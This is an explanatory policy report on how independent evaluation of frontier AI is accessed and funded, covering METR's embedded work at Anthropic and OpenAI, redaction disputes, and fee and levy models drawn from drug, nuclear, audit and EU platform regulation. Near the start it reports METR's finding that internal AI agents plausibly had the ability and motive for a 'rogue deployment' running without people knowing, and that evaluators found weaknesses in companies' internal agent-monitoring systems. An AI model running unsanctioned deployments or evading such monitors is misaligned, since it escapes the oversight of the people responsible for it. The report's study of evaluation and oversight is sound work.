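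In the most ambitious exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it, among other things, how they were using those models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

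METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, and that each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting detail was left out without a note. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but they did not have approval over the text.

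No company withdrew, and an uncomfortable finding appeared, but it was about the industry as a whole. A company facing bad news about itself alone would have had more reason to leave. The right to anonymise also makes it hard for readers to tell which company has the worst problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before release does not adequately manage its risks, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case for putting evaluators inside the company. A developer's ability to notice its own agents misbehaving depends on its monitoring, security permissions and staff, which an outsider cannot examine by sending questions to a model.

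Developers tried several versions during 2026.

| Host | Evaluators | Length | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One METR employee | Three weeks | Attacked part of the system that monitors internal agents; found new weaknesses |
| OpenAI, July and August | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | Investigated the break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, results in October | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks | Attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system; found new weaknesses |
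| OpenAI, pilot announced in 2026 | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months | First attempt by Apollo at embedded evaluation |
| Anthropic, from October | Six METR employees | Ongoing | Risk assessments for publication |

Even with people on site, the evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they handed a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues treat the investigation and the March exercise as useful pilots that were too short, too narrow and too thinly staffed to serve as a model for routine oversight.

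Having evaluators work on the developer's premises has a security advantage, because the developer can keep its secrets on its own hardware and rely less on the evaluator's defences. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an evaluator who works on site with a staff account will come across secrets unrelated to the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work and imposing a cooling-off period by contract.

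In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Amodei in promising independent evaluators employee-like access. According to Kalkar and colleagues, both companies made their commitments under public and political pressure, and Anthropic had also signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and has held early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

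### The dispute over METR's evidence

Two reports on METR's new position at Anthropic were both accurate, though they seemed to disagree about who would control the results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. How the two accounts fitted together became clear three weeks after the announcement.

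On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff who worked on it put the likely speed-up at about twofold for improving models on well-specified tasks (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

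Anthropic explained that rival developers could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would be useful to every rival, and a faster race is one of the things that worry people who want outside testing. But the company under assessment decides which details are too useful to rivals to disclose. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently, but they cannot see it.

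METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. It used that right fully, including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the supporting evidence is missing. This is better than undisclosed redactions, but readers must still take METR's word for the conclusion.

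The same access also let METR correct an impression that Anthropic had given. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The numerical difference is tiny, but an evaluator who had only tested the model could not have compared the two versions, and readers of the public one would have been more confident than the company was that the speed-up was below two.

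Charnock and colleagues proposed terms to settle some of this in advance. The developer would have a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control, so nobody could remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would state whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions and publish a detailed report at least every three months. METR's November terms met the condition on disclosing important redactions, but the redaction right was too broad, since "any non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator sees.

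As another remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving complete audit reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with a shorter version for the public. This would keep confidential details from rivals, and at least one reader outside management could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Access that depends on goodwill

Henry Papadatos, head of the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi, "What these companies are doing is good, but it's only based on their goodwill." Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Part of his complaint concerns evaluators' social ties to developers, but the point about revocation would hold without those ties.

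Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison makes the current arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The American inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants whom Charnock and colleagues cite as precedents work under federal law. Anthropic has already left AISI, an established tester, out of its testing of Mythos 5.1.

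METR told Curi that it takes no funding from the leading developers, and it credits independent funding with letting it choose the most promising research and keep that research accurate. This addresses the fear that an evaluator will soften a finding to keep a contract, but not the fear of losing access, which METR needs as much as any commercial firm does. November's redactions affected an evaluator that charges no fee.

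The evaluators largely agree with their critics about access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described the early tests as informal pilots and called for third-party evaluators with formal arrangements and access commitments. Supporters of embedding evaluators argue that it can begin now and become stricter over time. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

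Kalkar and colleagues see an emerging consensus on the minimum conditions an outside evaluator needs in the work of Conrad Stosz and his co-authors (2025), who also documented how little time developers allow for evaluations. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and evaluator agree on access, the handling of secrets, and the evaluator's independence and legal protection before the work starts. The evaluator would see whatever employees doing similar work can see. The developer would also have to provide anything else the evaluator asked for or give a specific reason for refusing.

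They also want a named senior employee to be responsible for the company's response to warnings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors. The company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

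Such a contract could bind a developer more tightly than critics of relying on goodwill suggest. If it guaranteed access for two years, a developer that ended the arrangement after one bad report would be breaking the agreement, and the evaluator could say so publicly. The developer would still decide whether to sign and whether to renew, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to sign. By September 2026 Amodei and Altman had committed their companies to embedded evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had signalled only general support.

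## User fees paid for each review

Under a user fee the developer still pays, but it can't choose the evaluator or negotiate the price. A public body sets the fee and either does the review itself or decides who will. Most of the evidence on such fees comes from American drug regulation, where companies have paid them for more than thirty years.

### The case for charging the developer

Northlight expects to make money from Lumen, and its decision to release the model creates the work of testing it. On this view, taxpayers have no more reason to pay for the testing than for Lumen's advertising.

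Fee income also rises with the workload. CAISI's $10 million a year stays the same whether developers submit five models or fifty, so each model gets less testing in a busy year. With a fee for each review, fifty models would bring in ten times as much as five, and the tester could hire for the extra work without waiting for the next budget. An industry-wide charge would not adjust to the workload automatically.

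A fee set in law also gives the tester some protection after a harsh report. Northlight could end a contract with a commercial evaluator whose findings it disliked, but it would still owe the public body the same fee for its next model.

### How drug companies pay for reviews

Until 1992 American taxpayers paid for drug reviews, and manufacturers complained that the reviews took too long. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay the FDA and the FDA commits to faster decisions.

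A company now pays $4,600,753 when it submits an application for approval of a drug if the application needs clinical data, and half that if it doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Once the drug is approved, the company also owes an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each version on the market, up to five per application.

The FDA aims to raise 80 per cent of the money from programme fees and only 20 per cent from applications, which makes its income much steadier than its workload. In the 2024 financial year, application fees fell about $70 million, or 25 per cent, short of the estimate, but programme fees exceeded theirs by 6 per cent, so the total was almost exactly on target, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. If programme fees had only matched their estimate, the shortfall would have cost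 the FDA about 5 per cent of its expected fee income.

In the 2025 financial year, drug review cost $1.76 billion, and fees covered 77 per cent of it. The fees and public money together paid for 5,153 staff-years of work. The FDA says the charges are "not a fee for service". It pools them, so a company's $4.6 million does not pay for particular reviewers' time, and an applicant pays no more for a difficult drug than for an easy one.

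Congress did not want fees to replace public funding, so the FDA may spend them only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. A similar minimum applies to the agency's whole budget, and Congress must approve the fee total each year. For 2025 the minimum for drug review was about $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Because the rule sets a minimum amount of public money and not a minimum share, fees could still come to dominate the budget. Companies paid $329 million in fees over the programme's first five years and $5.3 billion between 2018 and 2022.

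The formula for the yearly fee total includes money for extra workload, and the current five-year programme pays for 352 new posts. Funding a post does not guarantee that it will be filled. By the end of the 2025 financial year, the FDA's main drug centre had filled one of the four reviewer posts created with the workload money.

In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law requires it to meet these deadlines, but its power to collect fees expires every five years, and before each renewal it negotiates its next commitments with the companies that pay. FDA minutes of the latest talks show the two sides revising the commitment letter together. Consumer groups meet the FDA separately. At the sixth of these meetings, in April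 2026, officials outlined the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about transparency and public health (FDA, 2026).

The companies that pay the fees can change the terms. In the 2026 talks, the FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April, the industry appeared to have replaced it with a discount of about $2 million for trials at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The version published in August halves the application fee if at least one early trial is based in the United States, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). That dispute was about industrial policy, not safety, but the same people negotiate the review deadlines in the same talks. The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 keep the current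 review deadlines for new drugs, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII: FDA outlines goals, program enhancements in commitment letter*.

Late renewal is another risk. The president signed the last renewal on 30 September 2022, the day the old law expired. The FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay promptly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*. The current law expires in September 2027.

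### What fees and deadlines did to speed and safety

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by KFF Health News. It is hard to say how much of this drop was due to the fees, because the extra staff and the deadlines came at the same time and the FDA had begun speeding up some reviews before 1992.

The best-known warning about safety comes from Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that the FDA's approvals bunched up in the weeks before its deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Companies withdraw very few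 drugs, so the estimates are rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8 for withdrawals.

The difficulty of reviewing some drugs does not explain the pattern well on its own. Difficult drugs take longer to review and so may end up close to the deadline, but drugs approved after the deadline took longer still, and they were in the comparison group. In a letter to the journal that year, FDA staff disputed some of the data and reported that they found no statistically significant link in the agency's own records. Carpenter returned to the question with other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), which added safety alerts to the outcomes and again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut into the last stage of deliberation.

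Studies of faster review in general, rather than of deadlines, disagree about its effect on safety. Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. Grabowski and Wang (2008), who also used reports of side effects, found no such relationship. But slower review can harm patients by delaying their access to drugs. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access under PDUFA was worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The gain is an economic benefit converted into years of life, so it depends heavily on what the drugs were worth to patients.

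The evidence about deadlines is more worrying, but a tester could charge a fee without having a deadline. Extra reviewers can shorten a review without skipping anything, but they don't help a reviewer who still has an unanswered question a week before the decision is due. Developers would probably resist a fee that didn't come with a deadline, since drug companies got deadlines in return for their fees.

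When its time runs out, an AI tester that only reports can publish what it failed to determine, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an advantage over the FDA, which has to turn an open question into an approval or a refusal. Another remedy, in the proposed drug agreement, would let the FDA extend its deadline once, by three months, if an inspection finds problems at a factory.

### Nuclear regulators bill by the hour

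The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges applicants $337 for each hour its staff spend on a review, or $154 for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors, according to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At the full rate, a 10,000-hour review would cost about $3.4 million, plus the cost of any contractors. An applicant whose careful paperwork halved the hours would halve that bill, whereas a drug company pays the same fee regardless of the quality of its application.

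Hourly billing also makes it expensive for companies to ask questions. The first general meetings are free, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must start charging once the discussion turns technical. A small company with an unusual design may put off a conversation that would have revealed a problem early.

The NRC has less reason than a law firm to drag out work it bills by the hour, because Congress sets its budget and requires it to recover nearly all of that money from the industry. Billing more hours to one applicant lowers annual fees for everyone else but doesn't increase the NRC's budget. For 2026, it expected $188.2 million from fees for specific services and $630.6 million from annual fees, which is close to the FDA's 20–80 split. The hourly rate can still rise for reasons unrelated to the applicant. It rose from $318 mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer staff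 doing chargeable work, and so fewer hours over which to spread its overheads.

Since 1 October 2026 the NRC has also capped the total fee for many reviews, following an executive order by President Trump. The NRC (2026) announced that companies will know in advance the most they could have to pay. If a review goes over the cap, the applicant pays the extra only if it caused the overrun, and the NRC can't pass the cost on to other licence holders. Some commenters on the draft rule warned that staff would avoid work that might exceed the cap, and that applicants would have a reason to delay. The NRC disagreed, arguing that caps would push its staff to find the serious safety problems early. There is little evidence yet for either prediction, but a cap, like a drug review deadline, could discourage reviewers from continuing to look for problems.

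Hourly billing has a worse flaw for AI, because it gives the developer a reason to press for an early finish when the tester finds something suspicious. Lumen might need only one week of automated tests, but if it gave an alarming answer that week, it might need two months of work with specialists, and Northlight would pay for the extra time. Under a flat fee, the tester would bear that cost. The FDA's method seems better than either, since it pools flat fees so that fees from simple reviews help cover difficult ones.

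### What counts as a new model?

A drug company pays the fee because it cannot sell the drug without a review. For AI developers that submit models voluntarily, a fee would be another reason not to. Anthropic has already bypassed AISI once, when the testing was free. A user fee for AI therefore needs a law that makes review compulsory and defines which releases require it.

Drug companies pay a fee to apply for approval of a new drug, but not to file a "supplement", which changes the terms of an existing approval. They can currently get a drug approved for a rare disease without paying a fee, then add a common disease later through a free supplement. The proposed agreement would close this route by charging half the full fee for the first such supplement, according to Arnold & Porter.

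AI models change more often and less visibly. Anthropic followed Mythos with Mythos 5.1 within about five months, and developers also adjust their models and the software around them between named releases. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version tested, and that an updated version needs a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Requiring a full fee and a full review for every adjustment would leave the tester with an endless queue, but requiring them only for named releases would let a developer avoid the fee by calling a major change an update.

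| What triggers the fee | Why use it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A new name or version number | Anyone can see it | Release a major change under the old name |
| A large amount of extra training | The developer's records should show it | Improve the model with better tools or methods that need little extra computing |
| A jump in scores on a short standard test | It is the closest of the four to the danger itself | Train the model to do badly on the test |
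| Weaker safeguards or wider access | It covers new risks from an old model | Make the change in small steps |

No single trigger is good enough, but an annual fee could make the choice of trigger less important. It would pay for a short automated check whenever a developer made a substantial change of any of these kinds, and the tester would then decide whether the model needed a full review at the full price. For audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix of regular deep assessments and extra ones after a major release or incident. AISI's automated round takes one to two weeks, so developers would need permission to make routine fixes without waiting.

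Developers would also dispute some fee decisions. The NRC gives applicants 45 days to contest a fee cap, but Northlight's entire schedule for Lumen is six weeks. Paying at once and arguing afterwards would be more practical for the developer. Drug companies have 180 days to request a refund.

The definition must also specify what counts as a release. If the fee fell due only when the public got access, a developer could supply a powerful model to selected companies for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, without paying or undergoing a review. Through its voluntary process, the White House already asks for access to a model before developers share it even with trusted partners, and a fee could fall due at the same point. This would still not cover models that developers use only internally, although METR's work suggests that they can be dangerous.

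Fees are harder to apply to adapted models, because thousands of people can download an open-weight model and retrain it. Kalkar and colleagues would also apply the rule on fresh assessments to derivative changes. Charging the original developer for other people's versions would be unfair, and most of those people could not pay. A narrower rule might charge only businesses that sell an adapted model after removing its safeguards or adding a dangerous ability.

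### Few payers and small developers

The FDA collected programme fees on 2,781 products in 2025, whereas an AI tester might have five or six developers to charge. Suppose five developers paid equal shares of the tester's budget and one stopped releasing models for a year. The tester would lose a fifth of its income, or about ten weeks' spending. The FDA has to keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending, and a loss of this size would use up a reserve at the bottom of that range. An AI tester would need a reserve closer to six months, along with annual fees that continue when a developer releases nothing.

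The drug programme also excuses many applicants from the fee. The FDA can waive it for a small company's first application, for public health reasons, or where it would be a serious barrier to innovation, and drugs for rare diseases are exempt. In 2025, the equivalent of 51 full applications were free and 68 were charged. In 2022, about 75 were free and 45 were charged. Most of the free applications were for rare disease drugs, and only ten in 2025 came from small businesses.

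The FDA divides the sum it needs among the applications it expects to charge for, so each exemption raises the fee for the others. The increase is tolerable when dozens of applicants share it, but with only five AI developers, each would notice it and have a reason to oppose waivers. The NRC's approach would suit AI better. It excludes the cost of its small-business discounts ($10.4 million in 2026) from the total it must recover from the industry, so taxpayers cover it.

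Even a $300,000 fee, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues gave for an audit, could stop a small developer from releasing a model. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so a waiver should remove the fee and still require the review. Parent companies and affiliates should count toward a developer's size, or a large developer could avoid the fee by releasing its models through a subsidiary with ten employees. The current drug proposal would restrict the small-business waiver to American companies. An AI tester that copied this restriction would discourage small foreign developers from submitting models that Americans can download anyway.

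User fees can pay for the review of a model that a developer submits, but some of the most useful tests have no one to bill. DeepSeek, for example, would have had little reason to pay for CAISI's report on its security flaws. Research into better tests has the same problem. Public money or a broader charge would have to fund this work.

A drug company pays the FDA in advance and owes the same amount whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. If the company withdraws its application before the FDA formally accepts it for review, it gets 75 per cent back. After that, any refund is at the FDA's discretion and depends on how much work the staff have done. An AI tester that charges developers should be at least as strict about refunds, because a developer could otherwise withdraw a model after a bad early result and recover its money.

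Drug companies can also resubmit a rejected application without paying again. Under the same rule, Northlight could repair Lumen's safeguards and have the model retested at no charge, so it would save no money by disputing the finding instead of fixing the fault. If it came back four times with the same fault, though, other developers' fees would be funding its retests. Hourly billing from the second retest onwards would make Northlight pay for those retests itself.

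## Industry levies and pooled funds

A levy can pay for the work that user fees leave unfunded, because every developer above a certain size owes it, even those with no model under review. The money goes into a pooled fund, and the fund's administrator chooses and pays the testers.

### The case for a common fund

Northlight would owe its contribution whether a tester praised Lumen or found it dangerous, and the tester would depend on the administrator for its next job. Even Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, says the money should come from a pooled or government source.

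A fund could also support testers that would otherwise depend on one or two clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many testers are small and therefore vulnerable to this dependence. They considered donations too unpredictable to support a whole industry of testers. Donors have since supported METR generously, but they might not support ten such testers.

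Kalkar and colleagues add an argument from the economics of safety regulation. A company doing something risky usually knows more about the risk than outsiders do, yet it may spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Making developers pay for independent tests addresses the underspending, and outsiders learn from the results some of what only the developer knew.

### Three proposals for AI

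Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to create an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that was $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what a large listed American company pays its financial auditor. Five such companies would raise $50 million to $250 million, and donors could add more.

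An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set entry requirements for testers, such as experience attacking models and good internal security, and approve testing methods that could change with the technology. It would choose and pay the testers, and move each one to a different developer after a set period so that testers and developers didn't grow too close. Testers would also have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal doesn't depend on a new law, so the fund could start quickly, but it could punish a developer only in ways the developer had agreed to.

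The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) gives the government a larger role. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and supervise them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that opted in would pay a fee to help finance accredited auditors, including new ones. The clearinghouse, not the developer, would choose the auditor for each audit. The memo favors this over government testing partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

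Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, would take away that choice as well. A law would compel companies to pay in advance and give the fund the power to pursue those that didn't. One body would license the testers and check their work. A separately governed administrator within that body would hold the money, which it would divide among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the planned tests and continued monitoring.
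- **A protected reserve** pays for repeating tests, retesting models and responding to incidents. Documented evidence or risk releases the money, and neither the companies nor the original testers can veto its use.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers training, reusable tests and checks of testers' skill, through open grants with time limits.
- **Public reporting** pays for compiling and publishing findings from across the industry.
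- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, financial audits and the work of assigning testers.

Under this system, the administrator would invite bids to test Lumen. Northlight could give technical advice on the invitation but would have no vote on the winner. Each tester would submit a work plan to a committee with fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules. The committee would first reject plans that fell short on method, security, expertise or staffing, and compare prices only among the rest. If several testers qualified, it would choose by rotation or competition. Northlight could object to the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

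The tester would receive its money in stages, for example after collecting the data, handing over evidence that others could inspect, and submitting the final assessment. To be paid, it would have to use certified staff and follow its plan, or justify any changes. It would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, because knowing them might affect its impartiality.

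Bidding is the weakest part of the design for testing before release. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers average about two months between releases, and Northlight has allowed only six weeks for Lumen. Separate bidding for each model could use up most of that time. The administrator could instead take bids once a year, approve several testers, and assign one by rotation when a model arrives.

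| | Koivula and Tlaie | Federation of American Scientists | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers pay? | No, they agree to contribute | No, they opt in | Yes, by law |
| Basis of payment | Capital spending on general-purpose AI | An industry fee | Expected workload, on a sliding scale |
| Who assigns the tester | An independent non-profit | A federal clearinghouse | An administrator inside the licensing body |
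| Developers' part in running it | Advice, and a role in founding the fund | Government oversees the system | Technical advice only |

### The fee behind America's audit overseer

All three proposals separate paying for testing from choosing the tester, but their most developed precedent, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), does so only in part. The PCAOB oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Cato Institute's *Reforming PCAOB* recounts that Congress created it in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom showed that the audit profession's self-regulation had failed. An industry fee pays for the PCAOB, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The PCAOB's history is therefore good evidence that a levy can support an overseer for more than 20 years, but it offers much less evidence about whether an administrator can assign testers well.

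The calculation starts with the PCAOB's budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, must approve. The fee for 2026 totalled $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A company's share of the $280.3 million is its average market value over the previous calendar year divided by the combined value of all paying companies. A company with 1 per cent of the total would owe about $2.8 million, and it would owe the same amount if every company doubled in value.

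Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, according to PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Investment companies pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the formula counts only a tenth of their value. In the fee's early years, the 1,000 largest companies paid 87 per cent of the total, and just under two-thirds of the companies billed owed $1,000 or less (Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*).

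Most of the PCAOB's staff work on inspections. Each year they inspect every audit firm with at least 100 public-company clients, and they inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. For each audit they sample, they check whether the firm had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The PCAOB must then publish a report on the firm, so outsiders can follow its record over time.

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they sampled from the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023. The figure fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that earlier trends pointed to between 14 and 17 per cent, and puts the odds of a random drop this large at 1 in 14,000. Either the firms improved remarkably or the PCAOB became more lenient. The post leans towards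 the second explanation but calls any explanation speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process secret. It notes that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but none this time. That may be a sign of leniency, though a new board might simply publish less.

The PCAOB's political position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from Ernst & Young, one of the four largest audit firms (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The 2026 budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, and the board planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*).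 In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

The decline is gradual so far. In November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Its new five-year plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI overseer with the same priority would often act only after a dangerous release had hurt someone.

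### Europe's fee on large online platforms

The European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act and charges them for the cost. It divides the total among them by their average monthly users in the EU. The law limits each company's bill to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income in the previous year, so a company's profit or loss can affect what it owes.

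Counting users was difficult. The Commission relied in particular on estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb, according to the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). Meta and TikTok challenged the 2023 fee in court, arguing that the calculation was flawed and that it put too much of the burden on profitable companies while exempting loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*.

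In September 2025 the General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees, but on a narrower ground. It held that the method of counting users was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a "delegated act", a form of secondary law that sets general rules, instead of attaching it to the decisions addressed to each company (SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees*). The court left the fees in effect provisionally and gave the Commission 12 months to adopt the method properly, according to InnovationAus' *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*.

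Although the ruling did not forbid a levy on a few powerful technology companies, the case shows that such companies will go to court over the formula. A law creating an AI levy should therefore set the basis of the charge and specify who may decide the details, and the administrator should publish its method before sending the first bill.

### Carmakers and the government share a research bill

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle industry jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. Both funders have a strong interest in the findings, since evidence of harm can justify stricter limits on exhaust fumes. Kalkar and colleagues report that the institute's Research Committee and Review Committee assess projects independently of the funders and of each other.

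An AI fund could copy both features. Some public money would make it less dependent on a few developers, and a second group of experts, who had not commissioned the study, could check it before publication. But carmakers face a milder conflict of interest than AI developers would, because a finding about exhaust fumes affects many manufacturers at once, while a finding about Lumen hurts Northlight and may help its rivals. The institute is therefore a closer model for research into testing methods than for a verdict on one company's unreleased product.

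### What should determine each developer's share?

Suppose a fund needs $100 million a year from three fictional developers. Northlight rents its computing power and loses money. Harrow is a large technology group that owns its data centres and earns most of its profit from advertising. Kestrel also loses money, and because it gives away open-weight models, it can count only the users of its own website. The invented figures below show how the basis of the charge changes their bills.

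| Basis of the charge | Northlight | Harrow | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of $2bn, $96bn and $2bn | $2m | $96m | $2m |
| Countable users of 450m, 450m and 100m | $45m | $45m | $10m |
| Net income, with only Harrow in profit | $0 | $100m | $0 |
| Market value of $800bn, $3,100bn and $100bn | $20m | $77.5m | $2.5m |
| AI computing, owned or rented, of $40bn, $50bn and $10bn | $40m | $50m | $10m |

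Koivula and Tlaie chose capital spending as the basis for the levy because it rises with the pace of development. But Northlight would pay almost nothing because its landlord buys the chips. Their narrower version, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI, would help Harrow but still charge Northlight almost nothing. Harrow would also have to estimate how much of each data centre is used for AI and how much for advertising, and it would have a financial incentive to underestimate the AI share.

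The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A levy based on users would have charged little for Mythos while Anthropic was keeping it from the public, although few models needed testing more. Net income is an even worse basis, since a developer can make a large loss while building something dangerous. Market value is easy to find for a listed company, but a private developer has no daily share price. Using market value would also make Harrow pay for the success of its advertising.

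Spending on AI computing, including rented machines, seems the best of the five possible bases for the levy. It tracks the activity that creates the need for testing, and the administrator can check it against suppliers' bills. It would undercharge a company that built a powerful model cheaply, so the levy would need a minimum contribution from anyone releasing a model above a set level of ability.

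Kalkar and colleagues' alternative is to charge for expected workload, taking into account major changes to a model, the access testers need and the complexity of the work. This should match fees to costs most closely, but it brings back arguments over what counts as a major change. Setting broad bands in advance, as they suggest, would make those arguments less frequent.

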